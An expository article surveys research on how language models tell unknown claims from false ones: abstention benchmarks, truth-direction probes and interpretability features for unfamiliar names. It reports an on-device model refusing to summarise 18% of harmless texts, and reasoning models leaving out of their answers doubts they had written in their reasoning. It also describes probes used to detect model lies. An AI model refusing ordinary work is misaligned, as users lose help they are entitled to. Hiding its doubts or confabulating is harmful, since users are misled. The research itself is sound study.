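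A larger model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 96% of the 54 cases before any such training, 1% after training on blank evidence, and 86% after training on a mixture of kinds. The 96% is partly due to the model's overuse of the label "not enough information". On the full test, it gave that label to 45% of the items, when 35% warranted it, and labelled 9% "refuted", when 23% were. It probably reported some false claims as undecided, the reverse of ChatGPT's error about Maduro.

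The same confusion can distort research that uses a model as a grader. *LLMpedia* (2026) has a model check encyclopedia claims against evidence, and forbids it to mark a claim "refuted" just because the evidence does not mention it. Without that rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a grader overcounts false claims because it treats gaps in the evidence as factual errors.

### AbstentionBench and its six scenarios

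Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than a gap in a text. *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts them into six overlapping scenarios:

| Scenario | Why a direct answer would be wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not produce one |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
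| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a person's views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a detail that the answer requires |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user is asking for |

"Answer unknown" and "false premise" questions require different knowledge. A model asked how many people will be alive in 2300 has to recognise that nobody knows, while a model asked what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry has to recognise that he never won it. The model's own ignorance is not the reason to withhold an answer in either case. The benchmark tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers but had trouble with all five other scenarios, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

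The benchmark's best-known finding is that training a model to reason makes it abstain less. The benchmark compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers started from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average, including maths problems from which the researchers had deleted essential information. The models often made up the missing information. They also frequently expressed doubts in their written reasoning that they left out of the final answer. A longer reasoning budget made s1.1 more accurate on answerable problems but did not make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less.

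The cause may be the training stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct, since checkpoints of another model, Tülu 3, abstained less after that stage. But two pairs of models are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The scores are also out of date. GPT-6 Sol's answers about the made-up organ fit the same pattern, but that test used different questions.

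### A premise that the model can use

A premise can be unsupported without being false. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added one unsupported premise to the question in each of a set of school maths problems and varied whether a model could calculate with it. One question about a total in dollars began with either "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" or "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". The problem supports neither premise. With the first, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that it could not determine the total. With the second, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42.

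Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters each saw 150 problems in every version. The premise was either usable or inert, and it concerned either a person in the problem or somebody new. Madiraju counted how often a reply flagged the question as unanswerable and how often it gave an answer. One reply can do both. When the premise concerned a person in the problem, the results were:

| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, inert premise | Answered, usable premise |
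|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Across both kinds of person, a usable premise lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised answering by 9 to 37. All sixteen differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Flagging fell less in the larger models of each family, but it fell in every model.

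Madiraju concludes that models check whether they have enough material to produce an answer more reliably than they check whether the source supports that material. The high rates for inert premises fit this conclusion, because a model can detect that the price is missing without checking where Jones was born. But the title is too strong, since the models flagged about half to four fifths of the questions even with a usable premise.

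Adopting the premise can also be legitimate. Someone who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may be setting a condition, and $42 is the correct answer under that condition. Madiraju makes this point and adds that the models in the main experiment had no instruction to reject premises from outside the problem, so the experiment shows what they do by default, not that they fail to check a premise when asked. The default matters most when the premise comes from a search result or another program, which has no authority to set conditions.

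Two further results are harder to defend as conditional reasoning. On questions about encyclopedia passages, models sometimes falsely attributed the made-up premise to the passage, writing "The passage states". And in a test with Gemma-4-E2B, Madiraju either deleted a value from a partly worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion and 35% after a replacement. Across the test, the model flagged only 34% of the wrong values, although it could have checked them against the problem.

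Gemma-4-E2B did worse when Madiraju told it to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The trial covered one prompt and one small model, so other prompts or larger models might do better.

### False premises about the world

A false premise is harder to spot when it depends on two facts. One question in *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to work out that these were the 2016 Games and then recognise that no Iranian won that class. The options are three real wrestlers and "I do not know", and only the last counts as correct.

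In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" for 46% of the 700 questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro for 29% and GPT-4o for 23%. Shafiei and colleagues then asked the models whether they had chosen it because they lacked the knowledge or because the question contained false information. The scores for the second reason were 23%, 26% and 25%, respectively. These are probably percentages of the "I do not know" answers, not of all questions, because GPT-4o's 25% is higher than its share of those answers. If so, Claude identified the false premise in only about 11% of the questions, and the models usually attributed a correct refusal to ignorance. They may have been right, because a model that doesn't know who won the 125 kg class can't tell that the premise is false. But the reason a model gives afterwards is weak evidence of why it chose an answer.

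Small models on phones and laptops can do badly even on simpler false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. The model confidently confabulated on 69% of 110 questions with a false premise. On the other 31% it either declined to answer or challenged the premise, and the grader did not separate the two. Three open models of similar size confabulated on 7% to 26% of the same questions, but they ran on different software, which may explain part of the gap.

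The Apple model declined fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions, so general caution would not explain these results. Its stated confidence averaged nearly 99 out of 100 on factual questions and was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The model also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, which was a separate fault because those texts contained everything a summary needs.

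### Why an omission is hard to notice

A text that refutes a claim contains something that conflicts with it, whereas a text that leaves the claim open may contain nothing relevant. This difference may matter for language models because most are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information for each token from earlier ones. Attention compares a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each earlier token, the key, and takes most of the information from the tokens whose keys match best. A sentence missing from the text has no tokens, so it has no keys for the query to match.

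*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on a very simple version of the problem. Each model received an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71% on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70%. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong into poems at a similar rate, the three models they tried found nearly all of them.

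Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without extended reasoning from 67% to 83%. Fu and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that attention has nothing to attend to at a gap. But the marker also makes the task easier by showing the model where to compare the two documents, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause. The scores are from early 2025. A short program can solve the task, so a model that can run code doesn't need to rely on attention.

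Madiraju found a similar pattern when models judged worked solutions. The largest judge objected to 29% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step, though a reader can sometimes fill in a deleted step easily. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a related result for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). They react more when the requester's claim conflicts with the evidence than when evidence is missing.

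### From "nothing found" to "does not exist"

Search tools often hide gaps because they return the closest passages even if none contains the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index for 557 questions. They then compared an ordinary search tool with one that reported finding no reliable results and warned that the index might lack the information.

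For three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5), this message raised the average share of "unknown" answers from 24% to 84% and cut wrong answers from 65% to 11%. It had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which abstained on 1% of the questions before and 3% after. They answered from memory instead, and got 39% of the questions right. Answering from memory is reasonable when a search returns nothing, since a gap in the index isn't evidence against something the model remembers. But they also gave wrong or hedged answers to about 43% of the questions, by a strict text-matching count. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence raised these two models' abstention to 17%.

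Some agents lose correct answers when a search finds nothing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all supporting documents from a search index and found that every model did worse with the search tool than without it. The failed searches should have counted for little, because the evidence was not in the index.

Neither experiment measures how often an agent concludes that something does not exist. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this inference directly. Its items come in pairs with the same question and the same list, which never includes the thing in question, and differ only in the list's coverage. One question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The right answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if it shows the top 20 results of a keyword search or covers only the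 main track.

With a plain prompt, all three models said "no" too readily:

| Model | Said "no" when "unknown" was right | Said "unknown" when "no" was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% |

Models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial. When Min and colleagues stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, Haiku 4.5 got both members of a pair right every time if the text stated how much the list covered, but only 15% of the time if the type of source implied it. So Haiku could apply the rule, but it often mistook a partial list for a complete one. When the models had to describe a list's coverage before answering, their first error was most often in that description.

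Lists of real conference papers gave similar results. Under the same prompt, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 98% of lists that were complete for only part of what the question asked about, but for only 28% of lists that left out titles. A stricter prompt can reverse the error. When given the rule but not asked to reason, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about these papers, even when the list justified a "no". All three models are smaller ones, so larger models may do better.

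For agents that can search in several places, a justified "no" also depends on where they looked. *GroundEval* (2026) asks agents questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident, and gives full credit for a "no" only if the agent checked the places where such a report should be. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes building the distinction between missing and false into the software around a model. Each lookup would return a value, an empty match, an error or a notice that the data are out of date. An empty match could count as a "no" only if the designers had established that the source was complete enough, and an error never could. For example, an agent whose hospital database timed out could not report that there were no free beds.

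## Do models have an internal direction for truth?

The tests described so far use only what models write. Most studies of their hidden states first examine whether those states differ between true and false statements, which is an easier question than how not knowing a claim differs from knowing it is false. A hidden state in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for true statements lie further in some direction than the points for false ones, that direction is called a truth direction.

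### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for Meta's Llama 2 models with a method that needs little more than averaging:

1. Write statements and label them true or false. One of their sets follows the pattern "The city of [city] is in [country]."
2. Run the model on each statement and record the hidden state for the final full stop at one chosen layer.
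3. Subtract the average of all the recorded states from each one, so that the points centre on zero.
4. Average the true points to get μ⁺ and the false points to get μ⁻. The truth direction is the difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
5. Score a new statement, whose centred hidden state is x, with p(x) = σ(θᵀx). Here θᵀx multiplies the matching entries of θ and x and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "true".

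Marks and Tegmark chose to look at the full stop after an experiment with a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced the model's hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded which replacements pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacements at the city's name did so, presumably because they changed the city, and so did replacements at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Replacements at the end of the statement also had this effect, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.

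Many researchers instead fit θ by logistic regression, which chooses the direction whose scores best match the labels. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression can tilt θ away from the truth direction to separate the true and false statements more cleanly. The mean difference avoids that problem. When the new statements are of the same kind as the training ones, Marks and Tegmark add a correction, which gives σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ describes how the numbers vary together within the true group and within the false group.

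### Where an unknown claim lands

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the training set contained four statements whose hidden states averaged (3, 2).

| Statement | Hidden state | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.88 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Japan | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0.12 |
| Tokyo is in France | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 0.12 |

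The centred averages are μ⁺ = (1, 0) and μ⁻ = (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0) and the score is σ(2x₁), where x₁ is the first centred number. The probe sorts all four statements correctly.

Suppose three claims about villages that never appeared in the model's training data have hidden states (3.2, 9), (2.8, 9) and (4.5, 9). After centring, their first numbers are 0.2, −0.2 and 1.5, and their scores are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.95. The probe classifies two of the claims as true and one as false, and the third scores higher than "Paris is in France". The second number, 9, could distinguish all three from the probe's training statements, but θ gives it no weight because the true and false groups have the same average for that number.

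Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth the models were very likely to know. A direction fitted to such statements separates what a model has learned is true from what it has learned is false, but the fitting doesn't determine where unknown claims fall. A score near 0.5 isn't a reliable sign of ignorance, as the third village shows.

### Probes with and without labels

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their probe as a small three-layer neural network, so it could pick up patterns more complicated than a single direction. Azaria and Mitchell took hidden states from five layers, between the 16th and the last, of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth to check that it did not depend on one subject.

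A probe with labels can only learn what its labellers know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and centred the hidden states of the two groups separately so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not dominate. They then trained a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the sum of two penalties:

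- consistency penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence penalty = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first penalty makes the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second penalises it for doing so. Working out the penalties for Belnap's four values, and for an even split, shows what the method does to an unknown claim:

| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
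|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training penalizes every answer except "true" and "false", so it pushes every claim towards one of them. Burns and colleagues justify this confidence penalty by the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. That law applies to claims, such as the one about the coin under the cup, but not to what an agent knows about them. The method therefore suits only questions that the model can answer.

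Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models from 2022 or earlier, the method's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one of the models, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the hidden states still contained information that the answers no longer reflected.

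Training a probe without labels, though, does not guarantee that it finds truth. The training also does not determine which side of the direction means "yes", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites Farquhar and colleagues, who showed that once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, the most prominent remaining difference between the paired texts may not be knowledge.

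### Evidence that the direction matters

A language model learns which texts are probable, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones, so an apparent truth direction might only measure probability. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated city statements, probability and truth correlated at −0.63. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on sets like this one. Truth probes also worked across very different subjects. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" separated true from false Spanish–English translations with more than 95% accuracy.

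Even an accurate probe may read information that the model never uses. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that, in a simple class of networks, later layers can discard a feature that earlier layers separate perfectly. To test whether a model uses a direction, Marks and Tegmark used steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states and watching the output. They added directions fitted to city statements to the hidden states of false translations, or subtracted them from those of true ones, and asked Llama 2 13B to judge whether the translations were true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false translation like a true one, the mean-difference direction scored 0.85. It scored 0.97 for the reverse change, from true to false. The directions from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

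However, a mean-difference direction fitted to probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was generally poor at classifying statements as true or false. True translations also tend to be probable, which may partly explain these scores. The steering results are good evidence that the model uses whatever the proposed truth direction represents, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark add that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using their simple, uncontroversial statements. An unknown claim can be true without being commonly believed or verifiable.

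### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes and those of Burns and colleagues on LLaMA 30b (the model is named in their summary post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*) and found that both failed in very basic ways. In the best-known failure, a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" could not tell true from false among negated statements like "Paris is not in Japan". A probe that detected truth should have managed this, because the negated statements draw on the same facts. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

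In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second direction. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account says that truth shifts the hidden state by roughly

τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P,

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is one whose meaning reverses with the word "not". True affirmative statements shift by t_G + t_P and true negated ones by t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, t_G + t_P. How well this mixture separates negated statements depends on

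(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe classifies negated statements correctly. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them. If t_P is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

The remedy is to train the probe on both affirmative and negated statements and to fit two directions separately. As *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the probe fits one direction to the truth labels and another to the labels "affirmative" and "negated", then classifies each statement by its hidden state's positions along the two. According to a LessWrong summary of *Truth is Universal*, this probe classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected 95% of lies in 52 more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for the method of Burns and colleagues.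 The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A reply to a reader's question acknowledged that the experiments could not rule out that the truth direction, t_G, is itself a combination of other features.

The second direction tracks the form of the sentence rather than evidence against the claim. The two directions therefore don't give separate measures of the evidence for and against it, and the probe can still only classify the claim as true or false.

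### Is the fault in the probe, the model or the layer?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply to Levinstein and Herrmann that the inconsistency lies in the model. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and beat guessing on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. They beat guessing on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the 70B version trained to follow instructions. The type of probe hardly mattered in the stronger models.

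Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes do not create the separation themselves. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 in a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and 1.0 in the trained model, so training produces the separation. The comparison between models is less secure, because they tested only one layer of each model and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

How well a truth probe works depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple city statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, however, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. Probes at the middle layers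 separated true and false negated statements well.

The lengths of t_G and t_P explain the pattern. At layer 7, t_P, the direction that reverses with "not", accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and t_G, the general direction, for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. Marks and Tegmark had seen a matching sequence in Llama 2 13B. The directions separating true from false statements were opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same. The formula predicts this sequence when t_G grows from shorter than t_P to longer.

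Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so Poulis and colleagues describe the two-dimensional structure as a stage of processing rather than a general property of models. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's failure on two topics may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than the model's ability, though this would not explain every difference between the models they tested.

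Early layers may represent something simpler than truth, which Marks and Tegmark suggest could be "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both contain that link, so a probe that detects it will be right about the first and wrong about the second. Such a probe would also tend to mistake unknown claims for false ones. A village the model doesn't know has no strong association with any country, so the probe would tend to score both "the village is in Peru" and "the village is not in Peru" as false.

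### Unfamiliar wording and longer calculations

A robust representation of truth should survive a change of wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from four families. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the film character Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. For OLMo, whose training data are public, perplexity closely tracked how often the phrases occurred in those data.

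True and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 for the original simple statements and fell as perplexity rose for all three methods tested. One of these methods used the model's own True/False answers instead of its hidden states. The same decline appeared on three harder sets of questions. For exam questions, the decline was about as steep among those the model answered correctly as in the full set, so a correct answer to the standard wording does not show that the representation is robust. Translation also made true and false statements considerably harder to separate, even though it barely changed the perplexity.

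Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so a mismatch between training and test wording cannot explain the decline. They conclude that the representations themselves are fragile. But some of the decline may occur because a typo in a name or a bad machine translation can remove the information that makes a statement true. Negation was an exception, since probes trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as probes trained on the original statements did. This is compatible with the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because original and negated statements can each have a direction that cleanly separates true from false, even when the two directions differ.

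Larger models did not reliably do better. In one comparison, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline, and the small Gemma-3 4B had the shallowest. Bao and colleagues found that larger models represent truth more consistently across negation, but this consistency evidently does not extend to every change of form.

A statement can also be too complicated for a probe to classify even when the model has all the relevant facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on these statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.8, and probes trained on simple city statements did much worse on the five-city statements. The difficulty began once the list had three cities. Probes could separate true sums from false ones when the sums had one operation, but the hidden states for true and false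 sums with two or three operations largely overlapped. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions correctly, and they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

They also found that placing a simple fact between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:" made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. A probe's output thus depends on the prompt, the layer, the wording and the amount of calculation. Any of these may be why a known claim gets a weak or unstable score, so such a score does not show that the model lacks the fact.

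### How a truth direction could emerge

It is not obvious why a truth direction should form, since developers train a model to predict text, not to label statements as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so a model that recognises one false statement can better predict the next.

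They demonstrate this in a tiny one-layer transformer. Each training example has two subjects and two attributes, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing whether the first pair is correct therefore helps to predict the second attribute. As the number of possible attributes grows, the reduction in uncertainty approaches H₂(ρ), the binary entropy of ρ. This is 1 bit per example when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

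Training with ρ = 0.99 had two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attribute for nearly every subject, and it predicted that attribute even after a false first pair. A linear boundary could separate the hidden states of true and false examples only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false first pair.

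The separation arises from a comparison. The subject's token adds the attribute that the model has memorised for it and subtracts a vector for the subject itself. The attribute's token adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts a vector for itself. The total is

(memorised attribute − stated attribute) + (subject of the stated attribute − stated subject).

If the statement is true, both brackets cancel. If every vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the squared length of the total is 0 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. The model then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, a standard step called normalisation. The hidden state is shorter for a true statement, so normalisation shrinks it less and the prediction of the next attribute is stronger. A straight cut can separate true statements from false ones only after normalisation.

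Larger models share some of this behaviour. Small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on paired English sentences, went through the same two phases. In Llama 3 8B, the correct final word of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and steering along the truth direction raised its probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible way a truth direction could form, and their data are much simpler than real text.

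Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text may only show that denials cluster. In a set of news articles, they found that two events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But those labels describe whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

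### Claims the model never memorised

The comparison depends on a memorised attribute. Almost every subject in the toy model has one, but the same arithmetic suggests what would happen without it. If the model has a vector for a subject but has memorised no attribute for it, the first bracket contains only the stated attribute, with a minus sign, and nothing cancels. The squared length is then 3, much closer to the 4 of a false statement than to the 0 of a true one. If the subject is so new that its token contributes nothing, the squared length is 2, halfway between the two.

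On this account, an unknown claim resembles a false one because neither matches a memorised fact. Only the false claim conflicts with a memorised fact, since the model has none about the unknown claim, but a probe that mainly detects whether the parts cancel would largely miss this difference. It would then make a closed-world inference, turning ⟨0, 0⟩ into ⟨0, 1⟩. The calculation extrapolates from a one-layer model, and a real model has many more layers in which to register that its memory returned nothing. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a two-way truth probe will tend to classify unknown claims as false, even though its training labels don't require this.

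## How does a model detect that it lacks knowledge, and when does it say so?

A model could avoid treating an unknown claim as false if it detected that it lacks knowledge of the claim's subject. Several models contain features that do roughly this for names, and these features affect both whether the model answers and what it can recall.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found these features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few active features from a list of many thousands:

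x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ and an activation aⱼ, and b is a constant. At any given token, most features have an activation of zero. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs and checked what Google's Gemma 2 models could recall about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between. For each feature, they then calculated a separation score at the last token of the name:

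score = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

For unknown-name features, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers chose the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that a feature specific to, say, films would not be selected. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature activates on the known names "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the unknown names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff.

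An "unknown" name in this study may be invented, misspelt, or real but obscure, so the feature is not a sign that the entity doesn't exist.

To test whether the features influence abstention, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model abstained on some. Adding the unknown-name feature raised abstention to nearly 100% for all four entity types, and it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature lowered abstention slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

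The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, so these experiments show what the features can do under a strong intervention. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence of what the features normally do by altering the model's weights so that no layer could add anything along the unknown-name direction. Abstention then fell sharply. They had found the features in the base model, which has had no chat training, so chat training probably linked abstention to an existing signal.

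### How recognition affects recall

Gemma 2 recalls a fact about a name in two main steps. Early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads attend to that token, extract the requested attribute and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering suggests that the known-name and unknown-name features cause part of this difference. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to a known name, attention to the name fell, and when they added the known-name feature, it rose. The features probably change the key that the later heads match against, so recognition affects whether a fact reaches the answer position. If the unknown-name feature fired by mistake on a name the model knows, the model might fail to retrieve a fact it needs to refute a false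 claim, and the claim would then look unknown.

Features that influence whether a model abstains don't necessarily help it report accurately whether it knows something. Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", with "yes" and "no" as the options. The model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the name features changed its preference only slightly.

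### Three names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, influence one another when the model abstains. They found a group of "can't answer" features that the ordinary chat format switches on, whatever the question. Unfamiliar names add to these features' activity, while recognition of a name or topic suppresses it. On this account abstention is the default, and the model answers only when recognition is strong enough to override it. As a rough formula,

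push to abstain = default + unfamiliarity − recognition.

The researchers followed this through for several names:

| Name | Question | Recognition features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Which sport does he play? | Strongly active | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin | Which sport does he play? | Inactive | It cannot find a definitive record of him |
| Andrej Karpathy | Name one of his papers | Weakly active | A famous paper he did not write |

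For Michael Jordan, recognition suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the model names his sport. For Michael Batkin, an unknown name, features related to sport still push the model to name one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. Without the chat format, however, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is a reasonable way to continue a document but a confabulation as an answer.

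Haiku wrongly attributed "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark deep learning paper, to Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress abstention even though the model could not recall a paper he had written, so it guessed a famous one from his field. When the researchers weakened the recognition features enough, Haiku abstained. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the recognition features were inactive, and Haiku responded that it could not confidently name a paper.

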